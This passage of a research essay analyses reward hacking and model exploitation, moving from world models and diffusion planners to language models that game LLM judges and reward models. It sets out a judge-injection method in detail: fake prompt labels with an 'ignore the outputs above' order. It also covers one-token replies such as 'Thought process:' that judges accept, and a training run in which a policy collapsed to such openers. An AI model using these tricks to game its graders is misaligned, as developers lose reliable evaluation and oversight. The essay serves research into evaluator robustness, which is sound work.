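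Let $\hat{x}$ be the input that the world model predicts for a plan and $x$ the input that the plan would really produce. If $S$ is the evaluator's score and $V$ is the true value of the real outcome, the planner overrates the plan by

$$S(\hat{x}) - V = \big[S(\hat{x}) - S(x)\big] + \big[S(x) - V\big]$$

The first bracket is the world model's error. The second is the evaluator's error on a real outcome, such as a high score for a hand that only seems to grasp an object. Physics limits the second error because the planner must be able to bring about $x$. It limits the first only to the extent that the world model has learned physics. A planner that picks the plan with the highest $S(\hat{x})$ tends to pick plans for which one of these errors is large. Researchers call it model exploitation when the world model's error makes a plan do well in the model but badly in reality.

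### Fireballs that never formed

In 2018 David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber trained an agent inside a world model, a learned copy of a video game. In the real game, the player moves left or right to dodge fireballs from monsters across a room. The score is the number of time steps survived, up to 2,100. They trained the world model on recordings of random play to predict the next moment, including whether the player had died. The agent then practised only on these predictions.

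Some agents found ways of moving that kept the predicted monsters from shooting at all. If a fireball began to form, the agent could move to make it fade away. The agents could also read the world model's internal state, which made these faults in the model easier to find than from the picture alone.

The agent survived for nearly 2,100 steps in the most predictable version of the learned game but only about 190 in the real game, slightly fewer than a player who moved at random. Ha and Schmidhuber made the world model's predictions more random. At the best setting, the agent survived for about 920 steps in the learned game and about 1,090 in the real one. A trick that relies on an exact sequence of predictions stops working when the predictions vary, much as a pattern designed for one viewpoint fails from others. Still more randomness made the learned game too hard to be good practice, and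 survival in the real game fell to about 750 steps.

### Models that rank policies in the wrong order

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* defines model exploitation in the same way that Skalse and colleagues defined reward hacking. It keeps the reward function fixed and compares two transition models, one real and one learned, which give the probability of each next state after an action. The pair is exploitable on a set of policies if two policies in the set rank in opposite orders under the two models. A planner could then switch from one policy to the other and improve its results in the learned model while worsening them in reality.

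The main theorem matches the one for reward functions. If a set of policies contains an open set, meaning a policy and all those that differ from it only slightly, any two non-trivial models either give the policies in the set the same ranking or are exploitable. The same holds if the set contains only near-optimal policies or only nearly deterministic ones, so the problem remains even when a planner becomes good at its task.

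Skalse and colleagues' proof doesn't carry over, because a small change in where an action leads affects every later step, so a policy's value depends on transition probabilities in a more complicated way than on rewards. The new proof also compares the directions in which the two values rise fastest, but it varies the policy itself instead of its visit counts. If the directions differ at any policy, a reversal follows as before. If they agree throughout even a small region, the two models must rank all policies identically, because the values are ratios of polynomials, and such functions can't agree in one region and disagree elsewhere.

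With reward functions, a finite set of policies nearly always allows a safe proxy that differs from the true reward, but the paper shows by a counterexample that world models have no such guarantee. Suppose a robot starts in the kitchen or the hall with equal probability, and earns a point whenever it washes in the kitchen or sweeps in the hall. It has three policies: do the right job in each room, do the wrong job in each room, or always wash. The first always earns a point, the second never does, and always washing falls in between, so the ranking is the same however the robot moves between the rooms.

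In the counterexample, no model can rank the policies differently from the true model, so no model can do so and still be safe. The counterexample is less worrying than it sounds, because it removes the guarantee only in a case where model exploitation can't happen. Exploitation can still occur on other finite policy sets, even with just two policies, as when a robot has two routes and its world model is wrong about which one is blocked. The paper leaves open which conditions would guarantee that an imperfect but safe model exists.

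### How far ahead can a planner safely look?

These definitions count every reversal, however small. The paper therefore adds a tolerance $\varepsilon$ and calls two models $\varepsilon$-exploitable only if they disagree about some pair of policies by more than $\varepsilon$ in both directions. Suppose each step's reward is between 0 and 1. Let $\delta$ be the largest error, over all states and actions, in the probability that the model gives to any set of next states. The planner's effective horizon is $1/(1-\gamma)$, where $\gamma$ is the factor by which each further step of delay shrinks a reward. When $\gamma$ is 0.9, for example, the effective horizon is 10 steps. No pair of policies can exceed the tolerance if the effective horizon is at most

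$$H(\varepsilon, \delta) = \frac{(1+\varepsilon) + \sqrt{(1-\varepsilon)^2 + 4\varepsilon/\delta}}{2}$$

With a tolerance of 1 point and an error of 1%, the safe horizon is 11 steps. Extending it to 101 steps requires an error of 0.01%, so looking about ten times as far ahead requires a model a hundred times as accurate. This is partly because a tolerance of 1 point is stricter when the total possible reward is 101 points instead of 11. If the tolerance is always a tenth of the total possible reward, the same formula gives a safe horizon of about 12 steps for an error of 1% and 112 steps for an error of 0.1%.

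The paper uses a simple example to show that the bound is exact in the worst case. An agent earns a point for every step it spends on safe ground. One action keeps it there, and the other has a 1% chance at each step of dropping it into a pit permanently. The world model swaps the two actions, so each of its predictions is off by only one percentage point. With an effective horizon of 101 steps, the safe action is worth 101 points and the risky one 50.5. A planner that uses this model picks the risky action and loses half its reward.

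A learned world model will rarely meet the theorem's condition over a useful horizon, because $\delta$ measures the worst error over all states and actions. A model that predicts well wherever it has data, but is completely wrong about one action in one state, has a $\delta$ of 1, so its safe horizon is only $1 + \varepsilon$ steps. The actual damage may be much smaller if no good plan goes near that state, but the error itself may draw a planner looking for high scores there.

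### The most face-like image

A debate in 2022 concerned whether planners have to search in a way that finds such errors. It began with Eliezer Yudkowsky's argument that human values are fragile, so that leaving out one of them could ruin the future. Without boredom, for example, the best future might consist of one good moment repeated forever. In AI Impacts' *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, Katja Grace replied that faces are fragile in the same sense, because a face without a nose looks wrong, but a website that generated faces almost never made such a mistake. She showed eight unselected pictures from the site, though she had once seen a face made of green goo. She thought that if AI learned her values as well as it had learned faces, it might carry them out better than she does.

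Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, replied on Twitter that he would take notice when the supposedly most face-like image looked human. He meant the image found by searching for what a network rates as most face-like, whereas the website produced typical faces. The website's method trained two networks together, one to make faces and one to tell them from photographs. Another participant in the debate expected that if the second network were frozen while the first kept training against it, the pictures would eventually look obviously wrong to people but still fool the frozen network.

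A commenter objected that newer image generators don't maximise a score. A diffusion model starts from random noise and removes it in steps until a typical picture remains, and using more computation makes the pictures more realistic rather than more extreme. Diffusion planners generate trajectories (sequences of states and actions) in the same way. The commenter thought that a dangerous plan from such a system would be a workable plan that a poor evaluator had failed to reject, much like a realistic picture of a corpse made for someone who had asked for a happy person.

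Other participants replied that a system which only samples from human behaviour can't produce better plans than people would, and will repeat their mistakes. The commenter answered that the training trajectories could come from a world model instead. That would remove the limit, but the planner would then inherit the world model's errors. Another objection was that people often can't tell whether a plan will turn out well, though they can tell at a glance whether a face looks right. A single bad plan might also do great harm, unlike one bad face in a million.

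Although the commenter defended diffusion planners, they also said that increasing the evaluator's influence produces trajectories that score higher but are less realistic. If so, the influence should be set carefully.

Alex Turner argued more generally against maximising in the same year. If an agent considers every possible plan and picks the one its grader rates highest, its search includes every plan that would fool the grader. The problem grows with the number of plans. If 1,000 equally good plans receive grades with independent errors that follow a bell curve, the top-rated plan is overrated by about 3.2 standard deviations on average. With a million plans, it is overrated by about 4.9. Turner concluded that nobody should build agents that search this way, and that useful agents don't need to. Someone deciding how to get to a shop considers perhaps three plans, and doesn't want to find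 one that would trick their own judgement. Critics replied that agents that search harder may outcompete those that don't, and that people fall for scams and cults even though they consider few plans.

### What stronger guidance does to a diffusion plan

The commenter's remark about realism can be checked against newer research. Lee and Choi (2025), in *Local Manifold Approximation and Projection for Manifold-Aware Diffusion Planning*, describe how these planners combine realism with reward. The planner learns from recorded behaviour how probable each trajectory $\tau$ is, written $p(\tau)$. A separate network learns to predict the trajectory's total reward, $J(\tau)$. Each time the planner removes some noise, it also nudges the trajectory in the direction that raises $J$. With guidance of strength $\omega$, it aims roughly at the distribution

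$$\tilde{p}(\tau) \propto p(\tau)\, e^{\omega J(\tau)}$$

When $\omega$ is 0, the planner samples only realistic trajectories, as the commenter described. When $\omega$ is very large, it comes close to the maximising that Soares had in mind. Suppose an unrealistic trajectory is a million times less probable than an ordinary one. With $\omega$ at 1, the two become equally likely if the network scores the unrealistic one about 14 points higher, because $e^{14}$ is about 1.2 million. Doubling $\omega$ cuts the required difference to 7 points.

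Several recent papers support the remark. *Tree-Guided Diffusion Planner* (2025) describes the choice of guidance strength as a trade-off between following the guide and keeping the trajectory faithful to what the planner has learned. *Graph-Guided Safe Diffuser* (2026) reports the same problem with safety guidance for robots. Strong guidance can push a trajectory so far from the recorded ones that it satisfies the safety rules but requires movements the robot can't make, for example by exceeding its joint limits.

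Lee and Choi blame most infeasible plans on inaccurate guidance. A noisy trajectory could turn into many different plans, and the reward network learns to predict their average reward. The correct value is the logarithm of the average of $e^J$, where $J$ is a plan's reward. This gives more weight to the best plans. If a noisy trajectory is equally likely to become a plan worth 0 or one worth 4, the network predicts 2, but the correct value is about 3.3. Lee and Choi prove that for some noisy trajectories the resulting guidance error is at least proportional to $\sqrt{d}$, where $d$ is the number of dimensions in the plan, so this lower bound doubles for a plan four times as long.

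The proof shows that such trajectories exist, but not how often a planner encounters them. It also means an infeasible plan isn't always a sign that the planner is exploiting a wrong reward, because this error arises even when the network has learned the average rewards perfectly.

Lee and Choi's remedy corrects the plan after each nudge. It finds the recorded trajectories most similar to the current plan, adds as much noise to them as the plan has, works out the main ways in which they vary, and removes anything in the plan that doesn't fit that variation. The planner can then combine features of similar recordings but can't stray far from them. This restores some of the protection that physics would give, since robots actually carried out the recorded movements.

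A planner can also produce infeasible plans when nothing guides it towards a high score. *Generative Trajectory Stitching through Diffusion Composition* (2025) describes a planner that joins short trajectories into long ones. In a large simulated maze, it planned a route for a four-legged robot in nine pieces. The route started and ended in the right places, but one piece went through a wall. The paper suggests that the pieces were poorly coordinated. Some covered only two or three blocks of the maze, which seems to have left the piece that went through the wall with a longer distance to cover than any trajectory in the training data.

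A planner that chooses among finished plans can also pick one that begins with an impossible move. A common method generates many plans, scores them and carries out the first action of the highest-scoring one. *Improving Diffusion Planners by Self-Supervised Action Gating with Energies* (2026) points out that the score measures how desirable a plan is in the long run, not whether the robot can carry out its first step from where it is.

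The commenter was therefore right about guidance, but too optimistic in saying that diffusion planners don't fail the way a maximised face would. The objection that sampling limits ability also has some support. *Tree-Guided Diffusion Planner* notes that these planners tend to favour trajectories like those in their training data over new combinations, and Lee and Choi's remedy would strengthen that tendency.

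### Does an unrealistic plan merely fail?

A planner that follows an impossible plan still takes real actions, so the failure may not be harmless. The commenter considered it harmless because the plan can't be carried out, and the four-legged robot would presumably walk into the wall and stop. But if a planner carries out one step and then plans again, the first step may be possible even though the rest of the plan is not. A plan that satisfies every safety rule also gives little assurance if the robot can't follow it, because the rules were applied only to the imagined movement.

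In *Rejecting Hallucinated State Targets during Planning*, Zhao, Sylvain and colleagues (2025) built a small game in which an agent crosses a grid scattered with lava to find a sword and a shield, then fights a monster. The game ends if the agent steps in lava or approaches the monster without both items. The agent's planner uses a learned generator that proposes states to aim for. Some of these states can't occur in the game at all, and others can't be reached from the agent's current state. For example, an agent that has picked up the sword can't return to a state without it, because it can't put the sword down. A planner that assumes it can reach these states may commit to a route to victory that doesn't exist.

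Their solution adds a second network that estimates how many steps the agent would need to reach a proposed state. If $D(s, g)$ is the number of steps from state $s$ to target $g$, and the agent's next state is $s'$, the network learns from the rule

$$D(s, g) = 1 + D(s', g)$$

The distance is 0 once the agent reaches the target and infinite if the game ends first. For an impossible target, no state ever has a distance of 0, so each round of training pushes the estimate higher until the planner can reject the target. A network trained only on states the agent had reached would never see an impossible target and might misjudge one, so Zhao and colleagues also train it on the generator's proposals. They report that several kinds of agent made far fewer plans based on impossible targets and performed better.

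When the check works, the planner loses only the time it takes to generate and reject an impossible target. But the check is a learned evaluator, so a planner that searches for the highest-scoring plan that passes will tend to find plans that the check wrongly accepts.

### Designs that fail in the laboratory

The claim that unrealistic plans merely fail fits learned design better. In learned design, a researcher trains a model to predict how well a design will work, then searches for one with a high predicted score. For a protein, the search can change every amino acid in the sequence that the model reads. The researcher is in effect an input-space attacker, but without meaning to fool the model, and physics has no effect until somebody makes the protein.

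In 2022 Wicky and colleagues designed proteins with AlphaFold2, a network that predicts a protein's shape from its sequence. They started with random sequences and repeatedly changed them until the network confidently predicted a symmetrical assembly of several identical parts. When they made the proteins, most did not dissolve well, which often means a protein has not folded properly. They suspected that the search had found sequences that exploited the network's errors.

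They then kept the predicted shapes and used a different network, ProteinMPNN, to write new sequences for them. Most of the new proteins dissolved, and the structures they measured closely matched the designs. So the shapes were physically possible, and the problem was the original sequences. ProteinMPNN learned from real proteins which sequences go with which shapes, and it samples similar sequences. A search had pushed the original sequences towards a high score, and replacing them with more typical ones worked better, which supports the commenter's case for sampling.

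Trabucco and colleagues had tried to prevent the problem in 2021 by changing the model that predicts the score. Their conservative objective models start from a set $D$ of designs $x$ with measured results $y$. During training, a search follows the gradient from these designs to new ones, $x'$, that the model $f$ rates highly. Training then minimises

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_{D}\big[(f(x) - y)^2\big] + \alpha\big(\mathbb{E}[f(x')] - \mathbb{E}_{D}[f(x)]\big)$$

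The first term fits the model to the measurements. The second lowers the scores of the designs the search found and raises those of the measured designs, and $\alpha$ sets how strongly. A design far from the data can still score well, but only if the measurements support it strongly enough to outweigh the penalty. The drawback is that the penalty also lowers the scores of new designs that really are better. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* describes a similar precaution for planners, called MOReL, which treats any transition as a dead end if the world model's uncertainty about it is too high.

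A failed protein wastes laboratory time but seldom does other harm. The laboratory test doesn't depend on the network whose errors the search may have exploited, so the researchers learn of the failure and can add the result to their data. A planner that acts in the world has these advantages only if its failures are survivable and somebody notices them.

A more accurate world model would prevent many of these failures, but it would also help the planner exploit the evaluator. Suppose a robot's evaluator gives full marks when the robot's hand merely hides an object from the camera. If the world model predicts the camera's view badly, the robot may put its hand in the wrong place and get a low score. If the model predicts the view exactly, the first bracket in the formula is zero, and the robot can work out beforehand where to put its hand.

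## What limits remain when a language model writes the evaluator's input?

A robot that plans to hide an object from its evaluator's camera still has to move its hand to the right place. A language model in training has no such step. The reward model receives its reply unchanged, whereas printing weakened the adversarial patches.

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) describes this setting formally. The state is the text so far, each action is a choice of token (a word or a piece of one), and the next state is always the old text plus that token. The reward depends only on the finished string. A language model gives every token in its vocabulary a nonzero probability at every step, so it can write any string up to its length limit, unless the sampling software discards unlikely tokens.

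For any prompt, some policy outputs the highest-scoring reply every time, so in principle the planner can score as high as an attacker who sets the evaluator's input directly. Physics and causality no longer rule out any reply, and the only remaining limit is the difficulty of finding the highest-scoring one.

### Scores that depend on something outside the text

Physical limits apply again when the score depends on an outcome as well as on the words. Kwa and colleagues mention a stock-trading agent whose reward is its profit. Its orders are text, but an order that only looks clever earns no reward. Similarly, when a program is scored by running it against tests, one that only looks correct fails them, unless the policy is an agent that can run code and alter the tests.

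A reference answer gives weaker protection. Many developers train models on questions with known answers and use a second language model as the judge. The judge receives the question, the reference answer and the policy's reply, and outputs whether the reply matches the reference answer. The policy cannot change the reference answer, but its reply is still part of the judge's input.

### Replies that fool a judge whatever the question

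Zheng, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks*, tested how well a model could do on AlpacaEval 2.0 by giving the same reply to every instruction. In this benchmark, GPT-4 compares a model's replies to 805 instructions with those of a reference model. Replies that only praised themselves won less than 1% of the comparisons. A reply designed around the layout of the judge's prompt won 76.8%, after the benchmark's correction for length. The best verified result for a real model at the time was 57.5%.

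The judge's prompt is a single text containing the instruction, both replies and labels that mark where each part begins. The cheating reply imitates those labels. It contains an order to ignore the outputs above it, then a fake instruction to output nothing and two empty fake replies. If the judge treats the fake replies as the real ones, it is comparing two identical replies and tends to choose the first. Zheng and colleagues arranged the labels so that this choice counted as a win for their reply, even when the benchmark swapped the order of the real replies.

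They then added a prefix of odd-looking tokens. They found it by random search, repeatedly changing tokens, querying GPT-4 and keeping the version that worked best. This raised the win rate to 86.5%. They assumed that the benchmark's instructions were secret and used only ten public instructions for the search. Optimised tokens were ineffective against GPT-4 without the fake layout, so in this case people had to supply the main idea.

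Much shorter replies also work. In *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested ten replies that contain no answer on judges that had the correct answer. Four were a blank space, a full stop, a comma and a colon. The other six were common openings to a solution, such as "Thought process:", or the word "Solution" in four languages. The table shows how often each judge accepted these replies as correct, both on average across the ten replies and five sets of questions, and in the worst combination of reply and question set.

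| Judge | Average | Worst combination |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 80.6% | 95.1% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 66.8% | 90.9% |
| GPT-4o | 14.6% | 53.6% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 12.4% | 57.7% |
| o1 | 6.0% | 37.3% |
| Master-RM 7B | 0.1% | 2.9% |

Claude 4 Sonnet did worst when the answer was a single blank space, which it accepted for 57.7% of the problems in one mathematics test. These judges are all at least a year and a half old, so current ones may accept such answers at quite different rates.

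The last row shows a judge that Zhao and colleagues trained. They took 20,000 worked solutions, cut each one off after its first sentence and added these fragments to the training data as wrong answers. The judge rejected nearly all ten test replies, even though none of them was among these fragments. It also agreed with human graders as closely as GPT-4o did.

Other remedies were less reliable. Asking the 72-billion-parameter Qwen judge to reason first, then taking a majority vote over five verdicts, lowered its average error rate from 66.8% to 50.9% but raised the rate on one set of school arithmetic problems from 87.6% to 95.5%. Removing the question from the judge's prompt cut the rate on those problems to zero, but on a set of general reasoning questions the rate fell only from 62.3% to 50.1%. Zhao and colleagues suspect that large judges solve the problem themselves, which they cannot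 do without the question, and then compare the correct answer with their own solution instead of the policy's.

Many different replies can fool a judge. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* also describes a search through 1.5 million short sentences and words for ones similar in meaning to the original openers. One match, "Let's do this step by step.", fooled GPT-4o on half of the arithmetic problems. *AdvJudge-Zero* (2025) lists sequences of two to five tokens that can flip a judge's yes-or-no decision. Many are scraps of computer code or formatting, and some include the marker that opens the assistant's turn.

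### Did a policy find any of these by itself?

Zhao and colleagues began their study because one of their training runs had gone wrong. They were training a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on 30,000 questions, with the 72-billion-parameter Qwen model as judge. The smaller model's replies shrank to fewer than 30 tokens. In a later test on 5,000 new questions, 94.3% of its replies consisted only of "Thought Process:", and another 3% only of "Let's solve this problem step by step." The judge accepted about 90% of its replies.

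The policy arrived at the openers through training alone. The researchers tried the punctuation marks and foreign words later, and the run gives no evidence that the policy would have produced a lone colon.

The policy probably found the openers easily because they are the beginnings of ordinary answers, so it only had to stop early to produce one. It sampled at most 120,000 replies in the whole run, a small fraction of the possible strings but enough to include some solutions that stopped after the first line. After the judge accepted a few of these, training made them more common.

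Image generators also produce the evaluator's input directly. *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning* (2023) trained one to draw a given number of animals and used LLaVA, a language model that can read pictures, to help score the results. Instead of drawing that many animals, the generator learned to write something in the picture that LLaVA read as the requested number. In another test, the generator was rewarded for pictures that compress badly and eventually produced only noise. A robot in front of a camera could not produce that noise, but it could probably write the number with a pen.

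### How far can training go before the score misleads?

Developers usually try to prevent such failures with a KL penalty, a training cost that grows as the policy's outputs move away from those of its starting version. If the starting model $\pi_0$ writes reply $y$ with probability $\pi_0(y)$ and the trained policy $\pi$ writes it with probability $\pi(y)$, the KL divergence is

$$K = \sum_y \pi(y) \ln \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}$$

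Researchers measure the divergence between the policy and the starting model in nats, the unit used with natural logarithms. It is zero when the two models behave identically. If the starting model writes a particular reply one time in 1,000, a policy that always writes that reply has a divergence of $\ln 1000$, or about 6.9 nats.

In 2022, Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured how the true quality of replies changes with this divergence in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Collecting enough human judgements would have cost too much, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters, which they called the gold model, in place of humans. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on the gold model's labels for pairs of replies. Then they optimised against a small model and checked the results with the gold model.

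They optimised in two ways. Best-of-$n$ sampling draws $n$ replies from the starting model and keeps the one that the small model scores highest, which gives a divergence of $\ln n - (n-1)/n$. The alternative was reinforcement learning. With $d = \sqrt{K}$, the gold score followed these curves:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d) \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \ln d)$$

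The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ differ between the two methods and depend on the size of the reward model and the amount of data. In both curves, $\alpha$ describes the early gains and $\beta$ the damage from optimizing too far. The best-of-$n$ curve peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$. If $\alpha$ is 1 and $\beta$ is 0.2, the peak is at $d = 2.5$, which corresponds to 6.25 nats, or the best of about 1,400 replies, and the whole gain is gone by 25 nats. Larger reward models had a smaller $\beta$, so training could go further before the gold score fell.

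The KL penalty did not improve this trade-off. At a given divergence, it raised the small model's score but not the gold score, so it had much the same effect as stopping the training early. Gao and colleagues caution that this result may depend on their settings. Because the gold model stands in for people, they counted its labels as correct even where people would have been fooled, as the judges of the hovering robot hand were. They also did not study deliberate manipulation of the reward model, because they considered their policies too weak for it, and they warned that the curves might not hold for policies capable of it.

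### What later work changed

The curve for reinforcement learning also describes methods that have no separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fitted it to policies trained directly on human preferences, using GPT-4's choices to measure quality. The curve's typical error was half that of a quadratic in $K$. A quadratic in $d$, which Gao and colleagues used for best-of-$n$ sampling, did about as well as the reinforcement learning curve, so the exact shape is uncertain.

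Gao and colleagues had found no simple rule for how the curves depend on the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. They assume that the true scores of possible replies follow a bell curve with standard deviation $\sigma$. If the reward model learns from $M$ comparisons, and a fraction $p$ of all replies are relevant to any one prompt, the gain in true score is at most

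$$\sigma \sqrt{2 \min\{K,\ \ln(1 + 2pM)\}}$$

A larger divergence lets the policy select more strongly among replies, but the data limit how much anyone knows about which replies are good. Increasing the divergence beyond about $\ln(pM)$ nats therefore brings no further benefit and risks exploiting the reward model's errors. Ten times as much data raises this threshold by only about 2.3 nats.

Aouad and colleagues tested the rule with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For the smallest reward model, the largest gain from best-of-$n$ sampling grew in proportion to $\sqrt{\ln M}$, plus a constant, and this fit explained 99.2% of the variation. A fit using $\ln M$ explained 99.0%, which is too close to tell which form is right, though results from larger reward models favoured the square root.

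The experiments used at most 8,192 replies per prompt, all from the starting model, and trained no policy. They therefore cover only strings that the starting model already writes fairly often. A rare string that fools the reward model would almost never have appeared.

### A string with a probability of one in a billion

Suppose one reply fools the reward model completely, and the starting model writes it once in a billion samples. A training run that samples ten million replies has about a 1% chance of producing it. A search guided by the reward model's gradient edits a string directly, replacing tokens to raise the score. The reply's low probability under the starting model therefore doesn't hinder the search, though it may still fail to find the reply.

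A KL budget, meaning an upper limit on the divergence, works differently. If the trained policy gives a share $q$ of its outputs to a string that had probability $p$, the divergence is at least

$$q \ln \frac{q}{p} + (1-q) \ln \frac{1-q}{1-p}$$

The parts of this that depend only on $q$ can lower the total by at most $\ln 2$, so a budget of $K$ nats requires

$$q \le \frac{K + \ln 2}{\ln(1/p)}$$

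With a budget of 10 nats and a probability of one in a billion, the limit is $10.69 / 20.72$, or about 52%, so the policy could write the fooling reply about half the time and stay within the budget.

Best-of-$n$ sampling shows that a policy may use very little of what the budget allows. Keeping the best of 60,000 replies also gives a divergence of about 10 nats. But 60,000 samples are too few to be likely to include the fooling reply. The chance is only 0.006%, so this method would produce the reply about 8,600 times less often than the budget allows.

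For much less probable strings, the budget does begin to matter. The table assumes 10 nats and ten million samples.

| Probability under the starting model | Chance of sampling it at least once | Largest share the budget allows |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | Practically certain | 100% |
| 1 in a billion | 1% | 52% |
| 1 in $10^{200}$ | Practically zero | 2.3% |
| 1 in $10^{582}$ | Practically zero | 0.8% |

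The third row would fit a reply of 200 tokens, each with a one in ten chance of following the text before it. The last row is a real case, in which Kwa and colleagues ran a gradient-guided search for a 133-token string that would score highly on the reward model Starling 7B. Llama 2, their starting model, would write the string they found with a probability of about one in $10^{582}$. Using it for 1% of replies would require a divergence of 13.35 nats from Llama 2 and raise the average score by only about 0.02.

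A KL penalty can be weaker than a fixed limit on KL divergence, because a high enough reward can outweigh the penalty. With a penalty of $c$ per nat, the best policy follows the same rule as the guided diffusion planners, with $1/c$ as the strength of the guidance. The one-in-a-billion reply then becomes as common as all the others together if it scores $20.7c$ points more than they do. Zhao and colleagues set $c$ to 0.01 in the run that collapsed, which would make the required advantage about 0.2 points. Their judge gave 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The training software rescaled the rewards, so this is only a rough comparison, but it helps explain why the penalty did not prevent the collapse.

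### Paths made of small improvements

Training can still reach a very improbable reply if partial versions of it also raise the score. Suppose the one-in-a-billion reply has four unusual features, each with a probability of about 1 in 178. If only the complete reply raises the score, the policy has to produce all four at once, which takes about a billion samples. If each feature raises the score by itself, about one sample in 45 has at least one of them. Training makes that feature common, so the next one only has to appear among replies that already have the first. The search may then need thousands of samples instead of a billion. The policy that collapsed probably had a path like this, because it could have learned to stop a little earlier each time.

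*Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026) tested how much the starting frequency matters. It trained policies on mathematics problems with a language model as the only source of reward and no KL penalty. Each run lasted 300 steps and sampled 76,800 replies. Before training, the researchers recorded each policy's exposure to many possible loopholes in its judge and used this to predict which ones it would come to exploit.

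As a check, the researchers built a judge with a deliberate flaw: it accepted every answer that the policy had not put in a box, the usual format for mathematics answers. One policy began to exploit the flaw at step 150, after the judge had accepted about 300 such replies, just under 1% of what the policy had sampled by then. Another policy, which the researchers had not primed to produce such replies, wrote only 5 in the whole run and never exploited the flaw.

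The second policy did not face the physical limits that constrain a robot. It could write the reply, the judge accepted every instance, and no penalty discouraged it. But the reply's frequency of 1 in 15,000 was too low for the policy to learn it during training. The policy might have learned it in a run with many more samples, so a developer who relies on rarity has to consider how long training will last.

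### When a few extreme scores are enough

If scores followed a bell curve, a one-in-a-billion reply would score about 6 standard deviations above the average, and giving that reply half the time would raise the average by about 3 standard deviations. But a reward model's error on a strange string could be far larger, and Kwa and colleagues studied what a KL penalty does in that case.

A distribution of scores is heavy-tailed if the chance of exceeding a score $t$ shrinks more slowly than any exponential as $t$ grows. Suppose the chance is $1/t^3$, so that one reply in a billion scores above 1,000. If the policy raises the share of these replies to 1%, the average score rises by at least about 10 points, with a divergence of only 0.15 nats. If the policy instead uses replies that score above a million, it needs them in only one output in 100,000 to gain the same 10 points, and the divergence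 falls to about 0.0003 nats.

This advantage disappears with light tails. If the chance of exceeding $t$ is $e^{-t}$, gaining 10 points in this way takes about 10 nats at a threshold of 1,000, and raising the threshold does not reduce that amount.

Kwa and colleagues prove this in general. If scores under the starting model are heavy-tailed, some policy has an arbitrarily high average score and an arbitrarily small divergence from that model. When the heavy tail comes from the reward model's errors and the true quality of replies is light-tailed, such a policy's true quality is no better than the starting model's. They call this outcome catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target. If the errors are instead light-tailed and unrelated to true quality, relaxing the penalty lets true quality rise without limit.

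The theorem shows that the bad policies exist, but training may never find them. Kwa and colleagues also looked for heavy tails in two open reward models and found little sign of them. Scores for 16,000 strings from a Llama model roughly followed a bell curve. Scores for 30,000 strings of random tokens were harder to interpret but consistent with a light tail.

Gold scores still fell in the study by Gao and colleagues, so if their reward models also had light tails, those tails did not prevent the decline. Kwa and colleagues suggest that errors and quality are related in practice. The replies that a reward model overrates most may also be worse than average, so selecting for errors selects for bad replies. Kwa and colleagues conclude that the KL penalty alone cannot explain how well training on reward models has worked.

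### Policies trained to look for errors

Ordinary training rewards anything that scores highly, and many high-scoring replies are good. To see what a policy finds when it looks only for errors, Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, trained one to write replies that a target reward model rates highly and a second reward model rates very poorly. If $R_1$ is the target's score, $R_2$ the second model's score and $T$ the target's average score for normal replies to the same prompt, the policy earned

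$$\begin{cases} R_1 - \lambda R_2 & \text{if } R_1 > T \\ R_1 - C & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The constant $C$ makes the second case always worse than the first. $\lambda$ is set between 8 and 12, which makes a low score from the second model count for more than a high score from the target.

They compared this adversary with a policy trained in the usual way on the target's score, but for three times the number of steps that gave the best results. An attack counted as a success if the target scored the policy's reply above another reply but human judges preferred the other one. The judges compared about 50 pairs for each method.

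| Target reward model | Ordinary training, continued too long | Trained adversary |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward 27B | 20% | 100% |
| Llama-3.1-Nemotron 70B | 24% | 83% |
| Nemotron-4 340B | 18% | 79% |

In a separate test with a gold model instead of people, the adversary succeeded on 99% of its training prompts and the ordinary policy on 8%. The ordinary policy's replies were often good, with only small faults such as too much formatting.

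The adversary's replies were bad in simple ways. The Skywork model gave high scores to replies that just repeated the prompt, the 70B Nemotron model to long texts with gibberish in the middle, and the largest model to replies without punctuation. Both policies could write such replies, and the adversary started from an ordinary Llama model with 8 billion parameters. Good replies also raised the ordinary policy's score, so its training didn't push it towards these bad ones.

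The adversary depended on its second reward model to identify which high-scoring replies were bad. When Bukharin and colleagues gave the two models' scores equal weight, its success rate under a stricter standard fell from 93% to 16%. The adversary would also miss any error that both reward models share. A policy in ordinary training has no second model to identify bad replies.

*Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish* (2026) moves the search outside ordinary language. It trains a policy by reinforcement learning, but replaces each token the policy writes with a different token before the text reaches the reward model. This turns fluent text into gibberish, so the policy starts by sampling strings that a normal language model would almost never write. The policy receives only the score from the reward model, but this was enough to find strings that a person can see are nonsense and that the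 reward model scores extremely highly.

The attack needs no gradient, so it depends on sampling just as ordinary training does. It succeeds because the researchers changed which strings are likely. A policy that starts from normal language would probably never sample these strings, and a KL penalty would discourage frequent use of many of them, as it did with the string that Kwa and colleagues found.

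## Do richer action spaces erase the difference?

A robot cannot choose its camera's pixels the way a language model chooses the words of its reply, but it could come close by holding a screen in front of the lens. This possibility leads to an argument that physical limits protect evaluators only while agents have few tools:

1. Suppose an agent gains new actions, keeps all its old ones and faces the same evaluator. Its highest reachable score cannot fall, because it can always ignore the new actions.
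2. Some actions give detailed control over the evaluator's input. An agent might print a picture, build a screen or write to the file in which a camera stores its images.
3. With enough of these actions, an agent can produce almost any input, so the gap between its best score and an input-space attacker's shrinks towards zero.
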